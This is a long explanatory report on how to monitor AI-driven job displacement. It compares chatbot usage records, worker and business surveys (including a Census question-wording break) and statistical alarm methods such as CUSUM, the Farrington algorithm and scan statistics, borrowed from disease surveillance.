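Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the way classifiers assign tasks. An O\*NET task usually combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. A lawyer and a scientist might both ask ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph, one to draft a legal document and the other to write up research. The classifier receives only the paragraph, so it assigns a generic task such as "Edit written materials or documents." It assigned that task to more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET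 lists it. AI use by workers in other occupations is therefore counted toward the few occupations with generic tasks. This affects studies that use chat data to sort occupations, including those by Massenkoff and McCrory and the Budget Lab at Yale.

The survey also shows that AI use is common across occupations but far from universal within them. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 percent in August 2024, according to a summary by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026). At least one worker in five used it in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half did in only 40 percent. No task had an adoption rate above 70 percent.

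Occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation in who uses AI. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do the same work. This makes job losses harder to detect with occupational data. Suppose AI cuts employment of claims clerks by 10 percent at workplaces that use it, and a third of clerks work at such places. The occupation as a whole would then shrink by only about 3 percent, too little for the Current Population Survey to detect.

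Bick and colleagues also predicted each occupation's adoption rate from one of the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* and compared the predictions with what workers reported.

| Occupation | Observed exposure (Massenkoff and McCrory) | Predicted adoption (Bick and colleagues) | Reported adoption (Bick and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | Not listed | 81% |
| Customer service representatives | 67–75% | 61% | 30% |
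| Data entry keyers | 67% | 56% | 27% |
| Insurance claims clerks | Not listed | 61% | 34% |
| Receptionists | Not listed | 54% | 8% |
| Construction equipment operators | Not listed | 20% | 61% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, rigid procedures and limited technical skills hold back adoption among clerical workers. A more worrying explanation is that when a company installs a chatbot to answer its customers, the customer service staff may never use it themselves. They would truthfully tell a survey that they don't use AI, even as it took over their work. Massenkoff and McCrory find that customer service tasks increasingly appear in requests that companies' own software sends to Claude. The high exposure score for customer service may therefore be partly right, and a survey of workers may miss the kind of AI use most likely to displace them.

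The survey also draws its respondents from an online panel of volunteers, who may be more comfortable with technology than other people in their occupation. The researchers weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, and their results agree well with official figures on earnings and hours, but their estimates of AI use could still be biased. Estimates for single occupations can be based on as few as 20 people. With 20 respondents, the margin of error for construction equipment operators would be about 21 percentage points either way. The largest gaps between the predictions and the survey results are also the most likely to be partly due to chance.

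### How the choice of score changes who is watched

In *Employment Projections* (2026), released on August 27, the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced its own categories for comparing occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. An official classification would make it easier for different trackers to follow the same workers. But because the categories compare occupations with one another, they are poorly suited to showing whether AI use is rising across the economy.

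*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) measures exposure in wages. It matches more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills of 151 million American workers. It counts a skill as exposed if an existing tool lets a language model do the work, and weights the skill by its importance and pay. Computing and technology jobs, where AI use is already visible, account for 2.2 percent of the country's wage value. Administrative, financial and professional work that AI could technically do accounts for 11.7 percent, or about $1.2 trillion, and is spread across every state.

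| Measure | What it records | Main problem for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| *GPTs are GPTs* scores | Tasks a language model could speed up | Original ratings reflect the models of early 2023 |
| Observed exposure | Feasible tasks that people do with Claude, with extra weight for delegation | Covers one company's users and ignores how many workers use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers who say they use AI | Misses AI that works without the worker |
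| Iceberg Index | Wage value of skills that AI tools can perform | Counts a skill wherever a tool exists, used or not |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics categories | An occupation's exposure relative to others | Cannot show a general rise in use |

A monitoring system based on observed exposure would track programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers, while one based on reported adoption would track information security analysts and chief executives, 80 percent of whom use AI, and largely leave out receptionists. Theoretical scores also differ from one another. Bick and colleagues found that the best of six widely used scores explained 53 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations, while the worst, from 2018, explained less than 1 percent.

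An occupation's exposure score can change greatly with how its tasks are weighted, even when the task ratings stay the same. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) reports that 29 percent of the tasks of forest and conservation workers are highly exposed to AI, but those tasks take up about 4 percent of their time. For actuaries, 37 percent of tasks are highly exposed, and they take up 89 percent of the time. Weighting all tasks equally would therefore give the two occupations fairly similar scores.

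The cutoff for high exposure also matters. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) call an occupation highly exposed if its score from Anthropic's data is at least 0.5. That group has 5.8 million workers, compared with about 40 million in the most exposed quarter used by Massenkoff and McCrory. Edlich and Slok found slower real wage growth in their group but no detectable effect on employment. A concentrated effect is easier to see in a small group, but a small group misses effects outside it and is harder to measure in a household survey.

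### From exposure to jobs

None of these measures records job loss. Bick and colleagues use a simple model that shows what is missing:

percentage gain in output = sum over tasks of [share of all work × adoption rate × productivity gain].

Suppose claims clerks spend 20 percent of their time writing letters, half of them use AI for it, and those who do become 30 percent more productive at it. The clerks as a group can handle 3 percent more claims. The insurer needs about 3 percent fewer clerks if the number of claims stays the same, but as many as before if lower costs help it win 3 percent more business. Exposure scores give a rough idea of the productivity gain and surveys measure adoption, but neither includes the employer's staffing decision or the demand for the product.

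Chopra and colleagues say that their index does not predict job losses, and compare it to a map of earthquake zones. Workers with the same exposure can also fare differently. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

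Usage records do not cover hiring decisions, a gap Anthropic has tried to fill by interviewing employers. Its *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they described few layoffs but less hiring. As Anthropic customers, these companies may not be typical, but their accounts fit the payroll evidence on young workers.

### What the records leave out

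Each AI company has usage records only for its own users. If programmers switch from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's records will show growing use in programming and OpenAI's will show a decline, even if total use has not changed. Combining the records would solve this only if the companies classified conversations the same way.

Much automated use of AI models goes through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's published API data cover only requests sent directly to the company, but many businesses use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon. Even a direct request may contain little more than a claim form and an instruction to extract the date, with no indication of whether a clerk used to do the work or still checks the result.

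AI inside other software is harder still to track. Someone who accepts suggested replies in an email program may not count this as using AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. These gaps matter more for detecting displacement than for measuring AI's popularity, because employers who want to automate a task entirely are more likely to build a model into their own systems than to have staff type into a chat window.

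### The companies' interest, and the case for speed

AI companies profit from the technology whose effects they are measuring. A high exposure score is advertising for the product, while a finding of no job losses may weaken the case for regulation. The companies also decide what to count and when to publish. Still, Anthropic's unemployment study does not simply repeat the company's public message. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount. The company's economists later reported no clear rise in unemployment but a possible decline in young people's hiring.

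Outsiders can download Anthropic's task-level scores, but they cannot read the conversations to check how Claude classified them. Bick and colleagues found signs of misclassification only by comparing the published totals with their own survey. They had to leave Google's study out of that comparison because its task-level data are not public.

The best reason to use these records despite their faults is their speed. No other source can show day to day what work people are giving to AI. A sudden rise in bookkeeping delegated to AI could be visible within days, whereas the Real-Time Population Survey runs once a quarter and detailed employment data take months. That would help in deciding which occupations to examine more closely, even if it didn't show whether employment had changed.

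So far, publication has been much slower than collection. The June report included usage from early that month, a delay of a few weeks. But the scores released in March 2026 were based on conversations from August and November 2025, according to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026). In November 2026, the Anthropic Economic Index dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update.

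## Surveys that ask firms about AI and jobs

Usage records show which work people give to AI, but not what employers then do about staffing. Only a survey of firms can record, for the same employer, whether it uses AI, for what tasks, and whether managers then dismissed people or left posts empty. Survey answers are also confidential, so firms have less reason to misstate the cause of job cuts than they do on a public layoff notice.

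### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The Census Bureau has published results from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since 2022 and has asked about AI since autumn 2023. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, in every industry except farming. The bureau divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets a request every 12 weeks for a year. New results come out every two weeks, less than a month after the period they describe.

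Answering is voluntary, and Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10 to 15 percent. Late in 2025, about 20,000 businesses answered each round. That is enough to estimate a national rate of 18 percent to within about half a point, if the businesses that answer resemble those that don't. Figures for individual sectors have standard errors of 1 to 3 points. The bureau withholds about 28 percent of the state-level figures because they might reveal confidential information.

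From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent of businesses reported using AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The July figure was 21.7 percent, according to an analysis by the office-space company WeWork that appeared in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

Businesses also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives some advance notice of exposure. In 2023 they expected use to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were more accurate. Slightly over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

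### What firms reported about headcount

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau ran a survey supplement with more detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyze the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Firms that used AI made up 18 percent of all firms but had 32 percent of employees. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help employees with tasks. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71 percent said it had replaced only a small number of tasks.

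In the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, over 95 percent of firms asked about AI's effect on their total employment reported no effect. Another 2 percent reported a decrease, and a similar share reported an increase. Firms that don't use AI skip this question, according to the questionnaire (2025), so the 2 percent appears to be a share of AI users, which would be about 0.4 percent of all firms.

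These answers show the direction of the change but not its size. Private employers have roughly 135 million employees, so AI-using firms have about 43 million. If the 2 percent of AI-using firms that reported a decrease were of average size for that group, they would employ about 860,000 people, and a 10 percent cut at each would eliminate 86,000 jobs. If they were five times as large, the same percentage cut would eliminate 430,000 jobs, and the published figure would still be 2 percent.

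The headcount question also has no "do not know" option, although several other questions in the supplement do. Unsure respondents will probably choose "did not change", which would inflate the 95 percent figure.

Bonney and colleagues find that decreases in employment were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and had invested more in it. After accounting for both, they find no significant link between employees' use of AI for their own tasks and decreases in employment. This fits the concern that AI built into a company's systems displaces more workers than AI that employees use themselves. For early warning, the number of business functions in which a firm uses AI may be more informative than whether it uses AI at all. These correlations may not be causal, because a firm that is reorganizing may both invest in AI and cut staff for other reasons.

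### A false jump in adoption

Until autumn 2025 the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November the Census Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that measured use rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November. Epidemiologists would call the new wording a change of case definition, like the one that more than doubled reported AIDS cases in 1993.

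The bureau had good reasons to change the question. In test interviews, some respondents thought the old wording did not apply to them because they did not think their business produced goods or services. Others answered no even though they used AI for hiring or accounting. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, quotes these findings and supports the new wording. Kharazian also spoke to a Census economist who had opposed the change because the bureau would lose its record of how quickly adoption had grown since 2023.

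When a disease definition changes, the standard practice is to mark the break and apply both definitions to the same cases. The ratio between the two counts then connects the old series to the new one:

comparability ratio = rate under the new definition / rate under the old definition.

When American statisticians adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999, they coded most of the deaths from 1996 under both the old and new rules. The new rules assigned about 30 percent fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia but about 55 percent more to Alzheimer's disease, so each cause needed its own ratio for comparing old and new counts.

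The two published series on AI use don't overlap, so an analyst has to estimate what the November figure would have been under the old wording. Under that wording, use rose by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about 0.3 points a month. Two more months at that pace would have brought it to 10.6 percent. On that estimate, the 17.3 percent reported under the new wording is 1.63 times as high, and the change in wording accounts for about 6.7 points of the 7.3-point rise since September.

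The old question gave a rate of 4.6 percent at the start of 2024. The estimated growth since then depends heavily on how the analyst joins the old and new series.

| Method | Estimated use in early 2024 | Growth to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.6% | 4.7-fold |
| Multiply old figures by 1.63 | 7.5% | 2.9-fold |
| Add 6.7 points to old figures | 11.3% | 1.9-fold |

The uncorrected figure is certainly wrong. Correcting it by multiplying assumes that the old question always picked up the same share of AI users, whereas adding assumes that the AI users it missed were always the same share of all businesses. The second assumption is less plausible because few businesses used AI in earlier years.

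A single national ratio would also create false differences between industries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the change raised measured use by 47 percent in professional services but by 159 percent in manufacturing. If an analyst multiplied both old series by 1.63, AI use would still seem to jump by about 60 percent in manufacturing and fall by 10 percent in professional services.

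The supplement can partly connect the series because it has separate questions about AI in producing goods and in providing services. Researchers with access to the individual answers could count the firms that said yes to either. But these questions cover six months instead of two weeks, and a list of functions may remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget.

The bureau would have done better to give a randomly chosen half of each panel the old wording for a few rounds. With 10,000 answers to each version, one round would have been enough to estimate the national ratio to within about 7 percent, before allowing for survey weights. Estimating a separate ratio for each sector would have taken longer. The bureau could still run this test, although the ratio may have changed since 2025.

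### What executives expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. In paid online surveys of executives, as many as 80 percent of respondents can be impostors, according to one study the paper cites.

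More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, but only 63 percent expected no change over the next three. Another 18 percent expected a cut of less than 5 percent, and 8 percent expected a larger one.

| | Average effect on employment, past three years | Average effect expected, next three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.09% | −1.2% |
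| United Kingdom | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| All four countries | About 0 | −0.7% |

An average decline of 0.7 percent would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries. The executives did not give exact percentages, so Yotzov and colleagues counted every change above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If the cuts above 5 percent actually averaged 15 percent, the expected decline would be about 1.3 percent, not 0.7 percent.

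Employees were more optimistic than executives. In a December 2025 survey of about 3,000 people in the United States, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years. American executives are the fairest comparison, and their forecast was 1.7 percentage points lower. Executives know more about their firms' plans, but they may also feel pressure to present AI as a way to save money.

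The executives have a good record of forecasting their own firms' total employment a year ahead. That does not show that they can forecast the effect of AI, because there is no official figure to check those forecasts against. Changes in their answers may be more useful than the level. In Britain, the expected effect of AI on employment went from −0.8 percent in early 2025 to −1.4 percent about nine months later. British executives who expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

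The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), based mainly on 603 survey responses from American financial executives in late 2025, reports little sign that firms had cut jobs because of AI or expected to soon. Larger firms did expect to move from routine clerical jobs toward technical ones. Questions about total headcount would not detect such a shift, even if many clerks lost their jobs.

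### The Annual Business Survey

The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey is much larger, with a sample of 300,000 to 850,000 businesses depending on the year. Its long questionnaire lets researchers relate AI use to many other features of a firm. But the bureau does not ask about AI every year, and the results take about two years to come out. The 2023 survey covered 2020 to 2022, and its AI results appeared in autumn 2024.

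The Census Bureau (2025) reports that businesses adopting AI or any of four other technologies most often said their number of workers had not changed overall. Among those that reported a change after adopting AI, more reported an increase than a decrease. Nearly all of this happened before ChatGPT's release, so the results provide a baseline for older kinds of AI but no evidence about language models.

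### Who answers, and for how many workers

Small firms dominate any survey that counts each business once. Allen compares all American firms with those that responded to the Census survey and to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, the American panel that Yotzov and colleagues used.

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of Census responses | Share of Atlanta Fed responses |
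|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 90% | 38% |
| 50–249 | 4% | 17% | 8% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 1% | 56% | 2% | 27% |

Of the 20,000 businesses in a typical Census round, only about 440 have 250 or more employees, yet firms of that size employ more than half of the workforce. If 5 percent of firms that size had cut jobs because of AI, the sample would include about 22 of them.

The Atlanta Fed's survey puts AI use at 78 percent when it weights firms by employment, compared with 18 percent in the Census survey. Allen considers the difference in sampling and weighting the most important reason for the gap. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because the Census figure rises only to 32 percent with employment weights. The Atlanta Fed also gives executives a list of technologies, including robotics and image processing, which probably leads more of them to report using AI.

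Census respondents may also not know what happens elsewhere in their firm. About 10 to 11 percent say they don't know whether it uses AI, and others may answer no by mistake. According to Bonney and colleagues, firms whose employees use AI for work tasks employ 41 percent of all workers. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, which is very unlikely. Either many Census respondents don't know about AI use by their firm's employees, or the worker survey overstates it.

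The low response rate could hide job losses too. If 4 percent of firms had cut staff because of AI, but those firms were half as likely as others to respond, the survey would show a share of about 2 percent.

### Causes that firms do not report

Even well-informed managers may be unable to separate the effects of AI from the state of their business. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) uses a survey by the German research institute ZEW that asks managers how AI will affect their hiring of entry-level and experienced staff. Managers at firms with a sustained fall in revenue expected more negative effects on both groups than managers at other firms of similar size in the same industry. Struggling firms may be using AI to save money, or their managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In either case, job losses that firms attribute to AI would probably rise in a recession.

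The Census supplement cannot count jobs lost at a translation agency whose customers switch to an automated service. If the agency does not use AI, it skips the headcount question. If it closes, it can report that it has ceased operating, but it is not asked why. The supplement also misses contractors, because the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* tells businesses to leave them out of their employee counts.

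A slowdown in hiring is also hard to see in answers about total employment. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of firms' technical staff, finds that even sizable falls in hiring have only a modest effect on headcount within a year. If AI led a firm with ten employees to hire 20 percent fewer people than its usual two every six months, it would have 0.4 fewer employees on average and could truthfully answer "did not change". Across 100,000 such firms, there would be 40,000 fewer jobs.

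### Better questions

A survey for early warning should ask for facts that managers can look up, and leave most of the judgment about cause to analysts. These questions would cover most of the gaps:

| Question for each quarter | What it would add |
|---|---|
| How many employees left, and how many of their posts have you decided not to refill? | Losses without layoffs |
| For how many of those posts does software now do most of the work? | A link to AI that does not depend on the manager's view of the cause |
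| Which tasks moved from employees or contractors to AI, and how many hours a week did they take? | The size of the change, including contractors' work |
| How many entry-level and how many experienced people did you hire? | Effects on young workers |
| Did you lose customers to an automated service, or to a competitor that uses AI? (for all firms, including those that don't use AI) | Losses at firms that never adopted AI |

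Every question should allow "do not know" as an answer. Census interviewers already test whether respondents would need to consult records or colleagues, according to the *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol*. Firms may still be reluctant to give numbers. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook* lists a follow-up question about how many full-time jobs AI would add or remove by the end of 2028. The combined data contain only five answers, but the question went to a small follow-up group, so this is weak evidence of how many firms would answer in a larger survey.

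The same firms should answer every quarter. Analysts could then see whether a firm that moved tasks to AI in the spring left more posts empty by the following winter. The Census survey already returns to the same businesses four or five times, but it replaces them after a year. A year is too short if job losses appear nine to twelve months after adoption, so keeping firms in the survey for two or three years would be better.

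The current Census sample would be large enough for such a survey to be useful nationally. The six Census panels together get answers from about 2,600 large firms every 12 weeks. A survey would need about 2,200 each quarter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 percent in the share of large firms leaving posts unfilled because of AI. Results for single industries would require more large firms.

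Goldschlag suggests adding AI questions to the monthly survey of job openings and turnover. This could produce counts of hires and departures due to AI, not just the share of firms affected. But Beech notes that the survey samples only about 16,000 establishments, so detailed results would be noisy.

Longer questionnaires may also discourage firms from answering, and the Census survey with its AI supplement already takes about 20 minutes. Like Palagashvili, Goldschlag proposes linking firms' answers about AI to existing records, in this case the payroll tax records that the Census Bureau holds. Firms would not have to report hires and departures again, which would leave room for questions about tasks and unfilled jobs.

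## When a change should count as an alarm

Surveys, payroll records and benefit claims produce new figures every few weeks or months, and someone has to decide when a change is large enough to act on. Without a written rule, people tend to find what they expected. For instance, both worried and skeptical readers can find support in the Stanford payroll dashboard, depending on whether they follow only the occupations most exposed to AI or the gap between those and the least exposed.

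Random variation produces more changes for people to argue about. If a dashboard shows 40 independent series, and each has a 5 percent chance of an unusual move in any month, at least one will move unusually in 87 percent of months.

An alarm rule specifies in advance which data series to watch, what level to expect, how far above that level the series must rise to trigger an alarm, and who will then do what. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, recommend such rules as a more objective addition to epidemiologists' intuition, but warn that alarms are useless if they are too frequent to investigate properly.

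### A fixed limit

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the latest figure exceeds

limit = average of recent figures + 3 × their standard deviation.

The most basic version of the CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System calculates the average and standard deviation from the previous seven days, so it is useful when there is little history.

Seven values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Allévius and Höhle calculate that the chance of a false alarm is 1.55 percent per period, not the 0.13 percent that users of a three-standard-deviation limit usually assume. Applied every month to the 730 or so occupations in the Stanford data, the rule would produce about 11 false alarms a month instead of one. The chance is even higher when counts are very small, reaching 9.5 percent if the previous seven were two ones and five twos. Many occupations in a small state have that few claims.

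### The cumulative sum

A fixed limit catches sudden jumps but is slow to catch a small, lasting rise, because it judges each month without regard to the ones before. AI displacement will probably start as a small, lasting rise. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, suits that better because it adds up small excesses until they amount to something. Each month's figure first becomes a number of standard deviations above the baseline, z. Then

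S(this month) = max[0, S(last month) + z − k],

and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from piling up. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, analysts usually set it to half the shift they want to find quickly, so 0.5 is right for a shift of one standard deviation.

Suppose workers in exposed occupations in one state normally file 2,000 claims a month, with a standard deviation of 100. The next table applies k = 0.5 and h = 4 to ten months of invented data.

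| Month | Claims | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,040 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,930 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,110 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1,980 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,130 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2,090 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2,180 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2,060 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2,170 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2,150 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

In month 3, for example, S is 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The alarm comes in month 10. A fixed limit of 2,300 would not have raised an alarm, since no month came close to it. The CUSUM also gives a rough starting date for the rise. It was last zero in month 4, so the rise probably began in month 5, and claims have averaged 2,130 since then.

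The software company SAS publishes tables of how long a CUSUM takes, on average, to raise false and true alarms. These are its figures for k = 0.5, with months as the period:

| Limit h | Months between false alarms, watching for rises and falls | Months between false alarms, watching for rises only | Months to find a rise of 1 standard deviation | Months to find a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
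| 3 | 59 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 168 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 465 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 |

Each step up in the limit delays detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by two months and removes nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. A fixed limit of three standard deviations would take about 44 months to detect the same rise, though it detects a jump of three or more standard deviations slightly faster than a CUSUM does. Some operators use both methods.

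These averages assume that each month is independent of the last and that the analyst knows the true baseline. Neither assumption quite holds for labor data, where one high month tends to follow another, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. A CUSUM is also slow to detect changes in noisy data. One standard deviation is 5 percent of claims in the example above but about 19 percent for young programmers in the Current Population Survey, so even a fall of 19 percent in that series would take eight months or more to detect.

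### A baseline with seasons and past outbreaks

Claims rise every January, and neither method above allows for that. European health agencies mostly use a regression method that does, which Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, developed for weekly infection reports in Britain. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe the version that the UK Health Security Agency now runs every week. It fits five years of counts to

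log(expected count) = a + b × week + seasonal effect,

where the seasonal effect takes one of ten values depending on the time of year. The model lets counts vary more than pure chance would allow, as real ones do. From this it calculates an upper limit U that only 0.5 percent of ordinary weeks should exceed, and then

exceedance score = (observed − expected) / (U − expected).

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. If the model predicts 400 claims from insurance clerks, U is 460 and 490 claims arrive, the score is (490 − 400)/(460 − 400) = 1.5. Officials can rank the alarms by score and investigate the highest first.

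An outbreak two years ago would raise the expected count and make the next one harder to detect, so the method gives less weight to past weeks that lie far above the fitted line. If a week's standardized distance from the line is more than 2.58, its weight is one divided by the square of that distance. A week at a distance of 4 therefore counts one-sixteenth as much as an ordinary week. The original version of the method discounted too many high weeks, which lowered the baseline and caused more false alarms.

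Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested three versions on twenty years of British data. To know where the outbreaks were, they separated each organism's history into a baseline and its outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two back together. The original version raised false alarms in 1.63 percent of weeks and found 57 percent of outbreaks. The two newer versions had false-alarm rates of 0.76 and 0.87 percent but found only 51 and 53 percent of outbreaks. All three found over 80 percent of outbreaks that lasted seven weeks or longer. This is encouraging, because displacement by AI should last longer than most outbreaks.

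A simulation study of 21 methods, *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, found that none was good enough by itself for a large surveillance system. The most sensitive, including a type of CUSUM, raised too many false alarms. For AI displacement, the sensible combination is to take the expected count from a Farrington model and run a CUSUM on the differences between observed and expected counts. In *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) extended the Farrington method to find unusual sick leave across many companies at once.

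### Watching 730 occupations

With a limit of 4, each occupation produces a false alarm every 168 months on average, so tracking 730 occupations produces about four a month (730/168). Watching only for rises in claims halves that to about two without slowing detection. These averages hold even if the occupations are not independent, but the false alarms will then cluster, with none for months and then dozens when something affects the whole economy.

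Suppose claims rise permanently by one standard deviation in a few occupations each year, and a monitor that tests only for rises eventually detects every such rise. The share of its alarms that are real depends on how many occupations are affected each year.

| Limit h | False alarms a year | Positive predictive value, 10 real rises a year | Positive predictive value, 2 real rises a year |
|---|---|---|---|
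| 4 | 26 | 28% | 7% |
| 5 | 9 | 52% | 18% |
| 6 | 3 | 74% | 37% |

"Real" here means only that claims truly rose. If AI causes 10 of these rises a year, and trade, interest rates and other things cause another 30 of the same size, AI causes 23 percent of alarms at a limit of 6. Raising the limit could never bring that share above 25 percent, because a higher limit removes chance alarms but not the rises with other causes.

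There are several ways to reduce chance alarms without simply raising the limit. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published one in 1995 that controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst calculates a p-value for each occupation, which is the chance of a figure at least that extreme if nothing has changed, and ranks the occupations from the smallest p-value up. To hold the rate at 10 percent, the analyst finds the highest rank i for which

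p-value ≤ 0.10 × i / 730,

and raises an alarm for that occupation and every one ranked before it. A single affected occupation has to stand about 3.6 standard deviations above its baseline to qualify. If 20 stand out together, about 2.8 is enough. When nothing is happening anywhere, a false alarm still occurs in about one month in ten.

Grouping occupations helps more if AI affects similar jobs at the same time. With a limit of 4, twenty groups of about 36 occupations each would together give one false alarm every 17 months. If claims rose by a quarter of a standard deviation in every occupation in a group, a CUSUM on any one of them would take about 77 months to signal. Averaging 36 independent series cuts the noise to a sixth, so the same rise becomes 1.5 standard deviations, and the group's CUSUM signals in about five months. But if claims jump by three standard deviations in just one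 of the 36 occupations, the group's CUSUM takes 27 months to signal, compared with about two months for a CUSUM on that occupation alone.

A monitor can run at several levels. Allévius and Höhle describe a study of fox rabies in the German state of Hesse, in which researchers applied the Farrington method to 26 districts, three larger regions and the whole state. They identified the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000.

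Scan statistics avoid fixing the groups in advance. The best-known version, by Martin Kulldorff, tries thousands of windows, each combining some neighboring places with the most recent weeks or months. For a window with C observed and E expected cases, out of N in total,

score = C × ln(C/E) + (N − C) × ln[(N − C)/(N − E)],

provided C is greater than E. If there are 1,000 claims altogether, a window with 80 claims where the analyst expected 50 scores 8.1. A window with 20 where the analyst expected 10 scores only 3.9, since small counts double by chance more easily. The program keeps the highest score, then simulates 999 sets of data in which nothing unusual happens and records the highest score in each. If four of those beat the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. This allows for the thousands of windows, because every simulated set had the same number of chances to produce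 a high score.

In German data on meningococcal disease, the scan picked out four districts around Aachen that matched a confirmed cluster, while a test that combined the figures for all 16 states found nothing. For job loss, a scan window could cover a group of occupations that share tasks, in the states where those workers live. Checking the scan's alarm rate on older data first would be wise, because Allévius and Höhle report that in three medical data sets the simulated p-values were misleading and analysts had to use a much stricter cutoff to keep false alarms down.

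### What counts as normal

All of these methods compare the present with a baseline, and recent American labor data make a poor one. If an occupation had 2,000 claims every January except for 6,000 in the January after the pandemic began, its five-year average would be 2,800. Claims could then rise 40 percent from 2,000 without exceeding the average. Hiring data have the opposite problem, because a baseline that includes the boom of 2021 and 2022 makes an ordinary year look like a slump.

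Health agencies had the same problem. van Deursen, Raven and colleagues (2025), in *A “Pandemic-Proof” Methodology for Outbreak Detection*, found that reports of ten infectious diseases in the Netherlands fell significantly during the pandemic. To correct for this, they tried leaving out the affected months, replacing them with the same month of the last normal year, and replacing them with a longer average. The resulting alarm limits differed noticeably from the uncorrected ones but not much from one another, so correcting the data mattered more than the choice of method. The affected period lasted less than a year for malaria and more than two years for whooping cough, and it would presumably vary by occupation too.

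Other systems used a shorter baseline. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* set the limit using Brazilian data from the previous 8 or 12 weeks. The unusual conditions of 2020 also ruled out a five-year baseline in England, so the agency's daily COVID-19 alerts used a 42-day baseline that ended two weeks before the current date.

But a short moving baseline, like a trend refitted every year, can absorb a slow rise. Suppose claims start at 2,000 and grow by 10 a month, with a standard deviation of 100. The average of the previous seven months is then about 40 claims, or 0.4 standard deviations, below the current level. That gap is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM never builds up except by chance, even after three years and an 18 percent rise in claims. With a baseline fixed at 2,000, the CUSUM would raise an alarm in about month 14.

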